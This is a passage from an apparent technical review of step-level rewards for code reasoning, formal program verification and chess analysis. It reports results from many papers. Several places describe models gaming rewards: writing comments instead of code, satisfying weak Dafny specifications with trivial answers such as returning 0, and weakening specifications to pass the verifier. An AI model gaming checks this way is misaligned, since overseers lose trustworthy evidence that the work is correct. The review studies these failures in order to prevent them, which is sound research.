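Models could also collect reward by writing comments instead of code, because adding a comment doesn't stop a program from being completed. Dai and colleagues therefore had to give comments a neutral label of 0. With all their changes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 27.5% to 30.1%. The score also depended on which programs the line labels came from. Another model scored 28.2% without the labels, 26.9% with all of them, and 29.8% with only those from programs that failed but had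 a usable opening.

*FunPRM* also uses completions, but its steps are functions. To reduce noise in the labels, it adjusts them so that a reward model trained on them better predicts which finished programs pass their tests. The adjusted labels still estimate the chance of success, not whether a function is correct. When choosing among eight programs by o4-mini, FunPRM solved 80.9% of 131 LiveCodeBench problems and an outcome reward model solved 79.4%, a difference of two problems.

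The second line-level method, from *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), starts from a correct program. A stronger model changes one line at a time, sometimes altering what the line does and sometimes only how it is written. If the whole program then passes its tests, the new line is labelled correct. Since every other line is known to work, no later code can compensate for a mistake, so the label is closer than a completion label to showing whether the line itself is correct. However, the mistakes the stronger model introduces may differ from those the trained model would make.

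Weak tests affect this method too. Ye and colleagues found that some faulty lines passed MBPP's three tests, so they had a model write more. A reward model trained on the resulting labels correctly classified 84% of the correct lines in its test set but only 65% of the incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 18.0% to 18.7%, while the best outcome-only method reached 20.1%. With 80 attempts per problem, training with the line labels did better, at 63.8% compared with 62.0%.

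In the version published in November 2025, Ye and colleagues used a larger model and harder problems. Line labels gave 35.2%, slightly below the 36.1% reported for StepCoder, an outcome-based method. Labels for whole blocks beat StepCoder by 2.7 points. But with the block labels, Ye and colleagues also switched the training algorithm from PPO to direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a reward model, so the larger steps may not be the reason for the improvement.

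## Checking predicted program states against execution

Tests label code that a model has written, but an interpreter can also label a model's reasoning about existing code. If the model claims that `amount` is 45 at some point in a program, running the program shows whether the claim is true. Each predicted value is a step that can be labelled without a judge or translation.

Running a program is usually easier than predicting what it does, but Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* that the right environment can be hard to set up and that some programs run for hours. Their models predicted test results for their own candidate programs and used the predictions to choose among them, which raised the success rate by up to 5.5 percentage points.

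### Print statements as checkpoints

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, get the true values from print statements, which GPT-4o adds to each program. This function follows their rules:

```
def total(prices):
    amount = 0
    for p in prices:
        amount += p
    print(f'amount: {amount}')
    free = amount >= 50
    print(f'free: {free}')
    shipping = 0 if free else 5
    print(f'shipping: {shipping}')
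    result = amount + shipping
    print(f'result: {result}')
    return result
```

For the prices 20, 15 and 10, the program prints 45, False, 5 and 50. The model receives the program and the input but not the printed values. For each print statement, it writes some reasoning and then a prediction, and at the end it gives the final answer. A prediction gets a reward of 1 if it matches the printed value exactly and 0 otherwise. The final answer gets a separate reward.

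The rules forbid print statements inside loops, because a loop that runs a thousand times would print a thousand lines. Instead, the program prints the affected variables once, after the loop ends. Wang and colleagues drop any program that still prints more than ten lines.

This leaves the work inside the loop unchecked. The true running totals above are 20, 35 and 45. A model that writes "20, then 30, then 45" makes two mistakes that cancel out, so its prediction of 45 still earns the full reward. If the prediction is wrong, the label doesn't show which pass through the loop caused the error.

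Recording every state can take more tokens than a model is allowed. *CWM* (2025) presents a model from Meta that learned to predict the program's state after every line. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) gave this model about 8,000 tokens per program, and it ran out of tokens in 4.1% of its runs on HumanEval, a set of mostly short functions.

Current models also still make mistakes on loops. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93.0% of final outputs correctly on inputs that needed few steps and 77.0% on inputs that needed more. On the inputs that needed more steps, it correctly predicted 65.5% of states inside a loop and 63.5% of states just after the loop. The state questions can ask for several variables at once, which partly explains the lower scores.

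### Truth instead of validity

Unlike labels from a solver or proof assistant, these labels show only whether each predicted value matches the true run, not whether it follows from the model's earlier claims. If a model wrongly predicts an amount of 55 and validly infers from it that shipping is free, that conclusion is still labelled "incorrect". If the model predicts that `free` is True and then that `shipping` is 5, the second prediction is labelled "correct" even though it contradicts the first.

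### Extra credit for steps before other correct steps

During training, the model writes five responses to each problem. As in GRPO, each prediction gets an advantage based on how it compares with the other four responses at the same print statement. Wang and colleagues then add a bonus that depends on the later steps. If rᵢ is the reward for step i of n:

bonusᵢ = rᵢ × (1 + the average of rᵢ₊₁, …, rₙ)

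total advantageᵢ = group advantageᵢ + 0.3 × bonusᵢ

The last step has no later steps, so its bonus is just its reward. In the table below, the model gets only `free` wrong, and the other four responses get everything right.

| Value | True | Predicted | Reward | Bonus | Group advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `amount` | 45 | 45 | 1 | 1 + 2/3 = 1.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| `free` | False | True | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
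| `shipping` | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| `result` | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The penalty for the mistake comes entirely from the comparison with the other responses, so there would be no penalty if all five made the same mistake.

The bonus assumes that a correct step helps with the steps after it, which is reasonable where each value depends on the one before. But in the paper's worked example, the first five of the six printed values come from five different arguments of the function, so getting one right doesn't help with the next. The last step also gets at most half the bonus of the others, for no obvious reason.

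### Results with and without the print statements

CRUXEval consists of short Python functions. A model must predict the output for a given input, or find an input that gives a stated output. LiveCodeBench's reasoning tasks are the same but use contest programs. In REval, the model predicts which lines run, what value a variable has at a given line, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. StepCodeReasoner's main baseline is CodeReasoner, an earlier method that rewards only final answers. StepCodeReasoner reuses much of CodeReasoner's training data.

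| Model | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | REval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| CodeReasoner-7B | 86.0% | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| CodeReasoner-14B | 89.0% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| StepCodeReasoner (7B) | 91.1% | 86.5% | 82.9% |
| StepCodeReasoner (7B), no print statements in the test | 84.8% | 77.0% | not reported |

StepCodeReasoner leads only when the test programs contain print statements. Without them, it scores slightly below CodeReasoner-7B, which uses no step labels. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take this score as a sign that the model has internalized how programs run. Writing out the intermediate values clearly helps, but it lengthens answers on CRUXEval from about 310 tokens to about 470.

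The test sets may also favour StepCodeReasoner, because Wang and colleagues filtered the benchmarks too, removing programs that print more than ten lines. For Llama 3 70B, they report the same scores on these tasks as *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that at least some baselines were scored on the original, unfiltered tests.

### Separating the step rewards from the supervised data

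StepCodeReasoner is trained first on about 17,000 worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The ablations separate the effects of the two stages. The figures below are averages of the task scores in the paper.

| Training | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | REval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 76.0% | 71.5% | 61.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with step rewards only | 81.3% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
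| Worked examples, then outcome rewards | 87.3% | 82.8% | 71.2% |
| Worked examples, then outcome and step rewards | 91.1% | 86.5% | 82.9% |

The last two rows use the same worked examples, so the difference between them comes from the step rewards. It is about 4 points on the first two benchmarks and 12 on REval, which tests the kind of intermediate prediction that the rewards target. More worked examples would not easily make up the difference, since adding 12,000 raised the first-row model's overall score by only 3.3 points.

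The 4-point gains are less certain than they look, because the paper reports two scores for the outcome-only model on CRUXEval output prediction, 88.0% in one table and 84.5% in another. That difference is about as large as the gain. The paper also reports no test scores without the bonus for later correct steps. It shows only that training rewards were higher with the bonus.

ExecVerify provides a second test of step rewards. Tang and colleagues record each program's whole run and turn it into questions about which statement comes next and what value and type a variable has at that point. They sample up to ten questions per program, so they can ask about steps inside a loop without making the model write out every iteration. Half of the reward depends on the answers to these questions and half on the final output.

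Compared with rewarding outputs alone, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven tasks from 76.3% to 80.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from two REval tasks, predicting the next line (51.4% to 73.0%) and predicting variable values (67.2% to 74.5%). When only the questions about variables counted towards the reward, accuracy on the next line was only 54.6%, so the model mostly learned the skills that the labels tested.

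Questions about the next statement seem worth asking. Rahmani had CWM simulate long programs that repeatedly reassign five variables, and most failures began when the model wrote down the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the right command each time, CWM still had 90% accuracy after 128 commands.

Skill at simulating programs may not carry over to harder programming work. After further training on unit-test results, ExecVerify's model scored 57.1% on writing code, compared with 54.9% for the version without step questions. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites a less encouraging result from CWM's developers, who found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on execution traces raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9% but left its score for fixing problems in real software projects at about 18.5%.

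### Writing the reasoning from a trace

A developer can also build the reasoning from the true program states instead of checking it against them. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) run each program in a debugger that records every line and the values it changes. They then have Qwen3-32B rewrite the record as ordinary prose, and train a smaller model to imitate that prose.

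Training Qwen3-4B on the raw records cut its average score on reasoning benchmarks from 56.7% to 36.4%, while training on the records rewritten as prose raised it to 58.5%. But rewriting can introduce errors even when the record is correct. OpenAI's o3 judged the intermediate steps correct in 91.5% of the 200 samples it checked, compared with 73.0% for CodeI/O, a method in which the teacher model works out the steps itself.

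Maimon and colleagues apply the same idea at a far larger scale, to about 80 million explanations. They discard an explanation if it states the wrong final output. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on CRUXEval output prediction from 48.5% to 75.5%. The filter works like an outcome label, so it can miss wrong intermediate values.

Tang and colleagues object that a model trained by imitation only learns to match the teacher's text. Imitation penalizes an unexpected word in the same way as a wrong value and gives the model no feedback on its own mistakes. Checking the model's predictions against execution provides that feedback, but only for the values checked.

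In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches for problems in ordinary English. They turn programming problems into everyday stories, record intermediate values from a correct program, and have a model write reasoning based on those values. In reinforcement learning, they use the same values as K checkpoints, and a response that matches k of them gets a step reward of k/K.

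| Reward for Qwen3-8B | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.2% | 66.7% | 44.6% |
| Final answer only | 63.8% | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| Checkpoints | 65.2% | 70.5% | 47.5% |
| Reward model trained on PRM800K | 61.4% | 67.4% | 45.2% |
| Math-Shepherd reward model | 62.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% |

The checkpoints beat both learned reward models, but they add little to a reward for the final answer. Most of their 1.4-point gain in general reasoning comes from one of six benchmarks. The checkpoints may also penalize good solutions, since a model that solves the story problem by a different method may never calculate the program's values.

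### What these labels catch

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, had four reasoning models predict the outputs of 427 programs. They then read the reasoning behind the wrong predictions. Their counts for valid inputs add up to about 1,400 failures:

| Type of error | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Calculating 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
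| Indexing | 127 | Counting from −11 to −1 in a loop that never runs |
| Misreported output | 116 | Reaching "aaayyyaba" but answering "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaving out updates inside a loop |
| Unchecked facts | 99 | Treating 2,639 as prime |
| Misread input | 97 | Getting the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Taking a false condition to be true |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Giving the wrong MD5 hash |
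| Invented results | 34 | Making up large numbers instead of calculating them |

Labelling printed values catches any of these errors once the wrong value reaches a print statement. More than half of the failures began at simple statements such as assignments and arithmetic. StepCodeReasoner puts its print statements at these points, except inside loops. The computation error in the table happened partway through a loop, so a print statement after the loop would reveal the error but not its source. This labelling can miss a control-flow error if both branches lead to the same printed values, but ExecVerify's questions about the next statement could catch it.

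Correcting the first wrong value is often enough to fix the answer. Abdollahi and colleagues took 439 computation errors, gave the model its correct reasoning up to the error along with the right value, and asked it to continue. This fixed 258 of them (59%). Retrying without the correction might also have fixed some of them, and the experiment had no control for that.

The study covers only reasoning that ended in a wrong output, so it can't show how often step labels catch errors that outcome labels miss. StepCodeReasoner's results give some idea. On CRUXEval, CodeReasoner-7B got 85.6% of the answers right but only 63.5% of the intermediate values, while StepCodeReasoner got 91.6% and 80.7%. Exact matching also counts formatting differences as errors, which probably lowers CodeReasoner's scores more because it wasn't trained on this format.

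### What a correct value leaves open

The label covers only the predicted value, not the prose before it. A model could write that shipping costs $5 because the order contains three items, predict 5, and earn the full reward even if that reason is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model could grade the prose. But when they asked GPT-4o to judge predicted states, which should be easier, it was right only 72.6% of the time.

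Like a unit test, each label also holds for only one input, so a model that misreads `>=` as `>` in the function above loses reward only on an order of exactly $50. A correct prediction does not mean that the program is right. If the programmer had written `>` by mistake, the interpreter would set `free` to False for a $50 order, and a model that predicted the intended value, True, would lose reward.

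When the task is to find an input that produces a known output, several inputs may be correct, each with its own execution trace. The labels are fair only if they come from running the program on the input the model chose. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by not asking about intermediate states in this task.

Some programs can produce different traces from the same input. They may use random numbers, read the clock, or depend on a file or a network connection. In Python, even printing a set of words can give a different order on each run. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't suit asynchronous programs or those that use files or networks, and Tang and colleagues left random numbers and external resources out of one of their test sets. A developer could fix the random seed or replay recorded network responses, but the label would then describe only that run, and a model could lose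 reward for predicting something that could equally well have happened.

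## Proving assertions for every input

A program verifier checks an assertion for every permitted input, not only the inputs used in a test run. It reports a separate result for each assertion. These results could serve as step labels, although a true assertion can fail the check. The projects that train models on verifier output have mostly reduced that output to one score per program.

### From program to formula

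Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. In both, the programmer writes specifications and assertions next to the code. The verifier turns each one into a proof obligation, a formula that must be true if the program is correct, and passes it to an SMT solver, which looks for a counterexample.

The formula has to capture what the code does. One standard method starts from the condition that should hold after a statement and works backwards to the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand to guarantee it. For an assignment, the rule is a substitution:

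wp(x := e, Q) = Q with every x replaced by e

For a loop with no fixed number of passes, the author also has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every pass.

### Three checks for one loop

This Dafny program adds the numbers from 1 to n. `requires` marks the precondition and `ensures` the postcondition.

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
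  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The invariant s = i(i + 1)/2 leads to three checks:

| Check | What the solver must prove | Where a failure points |
|---|---|---|
| Holds at the start | 0 = 0 × 1/2 | The invariant, or the values set before the loop |
| Preserved by the body | If the invariants hold and i < n, the equation still holds after one more pass | The invariant, the loop body, or a missing invariant |
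| Implies the result | When the loop ends, s = n(n + 1)/2 | The postcondition, though the cause is often a weak or missing invariant |

The middle check uses the substitution rule. For s = i(i + 1)/2 to hold after `s := s + i`, the equation s + i = i(i + 1)/2 must hold before it. Going back past `i := i + 1` replaces every i with i + 1:

s + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

By the invariant, s equals i(i + 1)/2 before the pass, and adding i + 1 to that gives the right-hand side.

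For the last check, the loop ends when i is at least n, and the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n leaves only i = n. Without that invariant, the solver can set i = n + 1, and the verifier reports that it could not prove the postcondition, even though the postcondition is true and the code is correct. The proof fails because a line is missing, and a labelling system can't label a line that the model never wrote.

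### True assertions that fail and false ones that pass

Suppose the loop has only one invariant, `s >= 0`. It is true on every run, because s starts at 0 and the program adds only positive numbers. But the preservation check covers every state that satisfies the written invariants, including states the program never reaches. One of these has s = 0 and i = −5. After one pass, i is −4 and s is −4, so the verifier rejects the invariant. If the author adds `i >= 0`, both invariants pass. (Some verifiers work out simple bounds like this one themselves, but the same problem arises with facts they can't infer.)

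A labelling system that treats every rejection as an error would mark `s >= 0` as incorrect, even though it is a true step that needs another step to support it.

A false invariant can also pass, because the verifier may assume all of a loop's invariants while checking whether one of them is preserved. Suppose a model adds `i <= 3` and `s <= 10` to the original program. The verifier rejects `i <= 3`, since i can reach 4. But if it still assumes `i <= 3` when checking `s <= 10`, the next sum is at most 4 × 5/2 = 10, so `s <= 10` passes, although s reaches 15 when n is 5. A pass is therefore reliable only if the loop's other invariants pass too.

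### Partial credit for partial proofs

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier's separate verdicts in reinforcement learning. The models have up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its errors and submit programs. In annotation repair, a model receives a correct program and must write the missing invariants and other proof annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the code and the annotations.

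The reward depends on the share of proof obligations that the verifier can prove. Ma and colleagues sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called functions, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. If a task has N obligations in a category and the verifier reports e failures, the category's score is (N − e)/N, with a minimum of 0. The overall score is a weighted average of the category scores. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.5. With two postconditions and four safety conditions, a program that fails only one postcondition scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 ≈ 0.67.

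A complete proof adds 2 points. Changing the specification subtracts 1 point, and telling the verifier to assume something unproved subtracts 3. The number of obligations is fixed in advance, so a model gains nothing by adding an easy invariant such as `true`.

For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues also take intermediate facts from a reference proof and test whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove them. When they inserted these facts as extra loop invariants, even trivial annotations passed most of the tests, because the verifier could assume the facts it was supposed to check. Inserting the facts as separate assertions cut that pass rate to about a third of what it had been.

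The table shows the percentage of unseen Dafny tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, completed after different kinds of training:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, pass or fail | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

In code generation, the model trained with partial credit solved 28 more of the 124 tasks than the one trained with a pass-or-fail reward. Part of the reason is that partial credit, like Kim and Yun's tactic scores, still gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails. In annotation repair, the gain was only two tasks out of 129. Annotation repair is the only type of task that tests intermediate facts, but most of its programs had none left to test after Ma and colleagues removed the facts that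 the verifier could prove unaided. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether checking intermediate facts helps. They also come from the checkpoint that did best on the test tasks, which inflates the scores of all the trained models.

The verifier checks each obligation separately, but training combines the results into one reward per episode, which all the model's tokens share, as in ordinary GRPO. Ma and colleagues avoided rewarding individual turns because this led the model to add useless ones, and they did not try rewarding individual assertions. The experiment is good evidence for partial credit, but it doesn't test step labels.

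### Grades for single invariants

Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, come closer to step labels, because they grade one invariant at a time. They use UAutomizer, a verifier for C programs that searches for invariants itself:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier can't prove the invariant |
| 1 | It proves the invariant, but can't prove the program's final assertion with the invariant's help |
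| 2 | It proves both |
| 3 | It proves both, and faster than it proves the final assertion without help |

UAutomizer's invariants are often long and hard to read. In one program, x starts at 0 and rises by 3 on each pass, while y starts at 100 and falls by 5. The verifier's invariant for this loop listed 21 cases, which a language model condensed to 5x + 3y = 300. Pinto and colleagues kept invariants with a grade of 2 or 3 and fine-tuned small models on 7,284 examples. On 123 hard problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's share of correct invariants from 22.8% to 44.4%, while training on the verifier's original invariants raised it to only 29.3%.

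UAutomizer can find supporting facts such as i ≥ 0 itself, so it would probably accept `s >= 0` in the summing program. This makes its verdicts on truth more useful as labels than those of a check that relies only on the written invariants. Its verdicts on usefulness are weaker because it had already proved the training programs unaided, so a true but irrelevant invariant could get a 2. Only a 3, which depends on timing, shows that the invariant helped.

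The grades also served only to select examples, so the model never learned from the rejected invariants, and there was no reinforcement learning. *Quokka* (2025) likewise checks whether each generated invariant helps to prove a target assertion, and reports gains from fine-tuning on a benchmark of 866 problems. Neither project shows what happens when a model trains on both assertions labelled correct and assertions labelled incorrect.

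### An agent's claims about a code base

Programmers also ask models questions about existing code, such as whether a change alters its behaviour. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) have a model translate an agent's explanation into simple logical facts, such as "the value of x on line 3 flows to y on line 8". A logic program then checks whether the facts support the agent's answer.

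In one test, the agent explained 20 bugs involving uninitialized variables, five times each. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed 18 of those 88. When the model repeated the translation five times and pooled the facts, the checker confirmed 36, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs.

In another test, the agent judged whether 20 pairs of code fragments were equivalent. It called 12 pairs equivalent and was right about six. The checker rejected all six of the wrong answers among those 12, but also three of the right ones. In one of those three pairs, the fragments differed only in whether they used a `switch` statement or a chain of `if` statements. The agent also wrongly called two equivalent pairs different, and the checker accepted both answers.

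Each verdict covers a whole explanation, and Sistla and colleagues don't train a model on the results. They also leave checking whether the facts are true of the code to later work. An explanation can therefore pass if it argues consistently from a false claim about what a line does. To label individual claims, a developer would need to compare each one with facts from a compiler or another program-analysis tool.

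### Specifications that ask for too little

A proof is only as useful as the specification, and programs have the same loophole as mathematical translations that claim too little. This program meets its specification for every input:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < |b| ==> b[j] <= b[k]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition says only that the output is in order, which is true of an empty list. One way to find such gaps is to test the specification itself on correct and incorrect outputs. For the input [3, 1, 2], three possible specifications give these results:

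| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| [ ] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [0, 0, 0] | accepted | accepted | rejected |

"Same numbers" means that each number appears as often in the output as in the input. A developer can generate wrong outputs automatically by making small changes to correct ones, or by running slightly altered versions of a correct program. A specification that accepts many of these wrong outputs is too weak. Like any set of tests, these outputs can miss a gap in the specification.

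Models find these gaps during training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks, with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But one specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called that function.

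Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications and removed weak, revealing and trivial tasks, which left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a larger collection. On these, the smaller model's average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A 30-billion-parameter model later solved 31.1% with up to four attempts per task. Tan presents this as a rise from 9.7%, but 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward, not a success rate. The larger model's success rate before training was 5.4%.

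Tan's rewards also apply to whole programs. The larger model had access to the verifier's error messages between attempts but seldom used them well. Of 320 sampled test episodes, 90 succeeded, only three of them after a failed attempt.

When the model writes the specification too, the temptation to ask for less is stronger. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny code. With a reward for passing the verifier, more programs passed but their specifications became weaker. Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, which the verifier tests with two implications:

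- reference precondition → new precondition
- reference precondition → (new postcondition → reference postcondition)

The first prevents a model from excluding difficult inputs. The second would catch the faulty sorting specification, because a list can be in order without containing the same numbers as the input. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality, though slightly fewer programs passed. On 300 harder programs that combine several functions, the 14-billion-parameter model produced verified specifications for 14.0%, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

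These rewards also cover whole programs. Yan and colleagues chose not to use step rewards, citing evidence that outcome rewards work as well. Their comparison also depends on the reference specifications, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. The automatic pipeline checked only that these specifications verified, so some may be too weak.

Even a good specification covers only the program it describes. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, models had to fix bugs in real Python projects and verify a separate, simplified program that captured the required behaviour. Before training, 76.1% of the simplified programs passed the verifier, but only 59.6% of the fixes passed the projects' tests.

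### Timeouts, unstable proofs and cost

Many program proofs require undecidable logics, so solvers use heuristics to decide what to try next. A harmless change, such as renaming a variable or adding an unrelated function, can alter the search and turn a quick proof into a timeout. Engineers call such proofs unstable, and a label based on one can change even when the program's meaning stays the same.

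Ma and colleagues stopped Dafny after 30 seconds and Nagini, a verifier for Python, after 90, and counted timeouts as failures. They also used a fixed version of each verifier, which makes results easier to repeat but doesn't make an unstable proof reliable. When they reran the reference solutions for one Nagini benchmark, 14 of 106 failed to verify. The paper doesn't give the causes, but different versions or time limits could explain some of the failures. A labelling system could detect unstable proofs by repeating each check with several random seeds, and treat an assertion as undecided if the verdict changes.

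Verification already takes longer than running tests, and repeating the checks adds to that time. A test of a function like `Sum` takes a fraction of a second. Of the 362 verification problems that Pinto and colleagues used, 123 took UAutomizer more than 15 seconds, and 20 of those timed out. However, UAutomizer has to find the invariants itself, and checking written ones is usually faster. Verification was not the bottleneck in Ma and colleagues' training on small Dafny programs. Each training step took about an hour, and more than five-sixths of that was spent updating the model and generating text. They did not compare this with the time needed for rewards from tests.

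The human work can take far longer than the computation. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs, and about 20 person-years for the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel. Models can now write much of the proof for small programs. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 95.4% of the annotation repairs and 97.6% of the code-generation tasks. Those tasks came with specifications, and somebody still has to check that a specification describes what the program is meant to do.

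## Which domains suit automatic step checking

Program proofs need a good specification, and other kinds of reasoning have similar requirements. A symbolic verifier can label steps in a domain that has:

- **Formal claims.** "91 is divisible by 3" has an exact meaning, while "this approach looks promising" doesn't.
- **An agreed rule or reference for each claim.** Without one, the label may depend on a convention, as with the two definitions of arccot.
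- **Reliable extraction.** A program has to find each claim in the model's text, together with its assumptions, without changing the meaning.
- **Enough formal background.** The verifier needs the definitions and theorems that the step takes for granted.
- **An affordable check.** Training can require hundreds of thousands of labels.

| Domain | Example of a claim | Rule or reference | Extraction | Formal background | Cost of a check |
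|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 24 / 3 = 8 | Arithmetic | Easy for written equations | Very little needed | Negligible |
| Algebra | If 2a + 3 = −3, then a = −3 | Algebra | Harder, because steps leave out assumptions | Extensive | Usually low |
| Geometry | Two triangles are congruent | Geometric axioms | Hard, especially with diagrams | Limited in Lean | Often high |
| Program behaviour | `amount` is 45 after the loop | The language's semantics | Easy for values at marked points | The language and its libraries | Low for a run, high for a proof |
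| Board games | This move gives check | The rules, or an engine for the quality of a move | Easy in a fixed format | The rules are short and complete | Low for rules, higher for search |
| Rule-based assessment | Non-random allocation means high risk | A guideline, but only for the final rating | Easy if answers come from a fixed list | The guideline, but not the facts of the case | Low, but reference answers are expensive |

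Algebra and geometry differ mainly in how much formal material exists, which is one reason Safe's prover did worse on geometry.

### Claims about chess moves

Chess has exact rules, and programs called engines can estimate who is winning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) uses both to check a model's analysis of a position, in a method called verifiable process supervision.

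They first fine-tune a model on 10,000 analyses in a fixed format, which a program writes from the output of the engine Stockfish. Each analysis discusses three candidate moves, makes the same kinds of claim about each, and then chooses one. Because the claims always appear in the same form, simple pattern matching can extract them:

| Claim | Reference |
|---|---|
| The rook captures the pawn on f4 | The rules |
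| The move gives check | The rules |
| Black can force checkmate in three moves | The rules, but finding the mate takes a search |
| White will recapture with the queen | The engine's preferred continuation |
| Black is 3.2 pawns ahead | The engine's estimate |
| Black has an 87% chance of winning | The engine's estimate, converted by a formula |
| This is the best of the moves considered | The model's own win rates |

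Claims about captures and checks are either true or false, but a win rate marked wrong only differs from Stockfish's estimate at a particular search depth, and a deeper search might give a different number. The conversion of that estimate to a percentage is also a convention. The paper's formula converts a lead of 3.2 pawns to a 76% chance of winning, but its example analysis gives 87% for the same lead.

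The last claim in the table can be checked without an outside reference, by testing whether the model picked the move it gave the highest win rate. A model can pass this consistency check even if its win rates are badly wrong.

A claim about a capture or check gets full credit or none. A win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's, and the credit falls linearly to zero at a difference of 10 points. If the engine's win rate is 87% and the model's is 82%, the claim scores about 0.51. A missing claim scores zero. The total reward is a weighted average of these scores plus rewards for the format and the chosen move. The average gives more weight to the kinds of claim that are hardest for the model. GRPO then applies the total to the whole response, not to the separate claims.

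### What outcome rewards did to the analysis

Kim and colleagues tested the models on chess puzzles, in positions with 27 legal moves on average. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency | Captures identified | Checks identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 | 0.399 | 0.651 |
| Format, then outcome rewards | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 | 0.215 | 0.936 |
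| Format, then outcome and step rewards | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 | 0.615 | 0.988 |

In this experiment, outcome rewards made the model much better at choosing moves but made most of its analysis worse. Adding rewards based on step labels repaired the analysis and barely changed move accuracy.

Some of the damage from outcome rewards probably comes from models leaving out analysis rather than getting it wrong. The scoring counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 percentage points. With outcome rewards, the smaller Qwen3-4B had the worst possible scores, a win-rate error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0.0, which suggests that it had stopped giving usable win rates. Kim and colleagues also observed that outcome-trained models often left win rates out or gave nearly the same one for every move.

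The model still makes many errors in the checked claims after training with step rewards. Its win-rate estimates are off by 22 percentage points on average, more than twice the error at which the reward reaches zero. It also fails to identify 38% of captures, although the rules determine whether a move is a capture. The capture and check scores cover only moves that are captures or checks, so they don't measure how often the model claims a check that isn't there.

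Rewarding a model for certain claims should improve its scores on them, so evidence from other tests matters more. In one such test, the researchers changed the order of the win rates in the model's analysis and let it choose again. The model trained with step rewards changed its final move in 94% of positions, compared with 42% for the outcome-trained model. The stated win rates therefore seem to influence the choice of move.

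Three language models acting as judges also gave the analyses from step-reward training an average of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for analyses from a model trained on outcomes alone, without the fixed format. This comparison favours the fixed format, because the judges were told to give credit for concrete win rates and several candidate moves, and not to assess whether the numbers were accurate when judging relevance.

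### Grade-school arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. One check evaluates each written calculation, and another compares the final answer with the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct calculations | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Format, then outcome rewards | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
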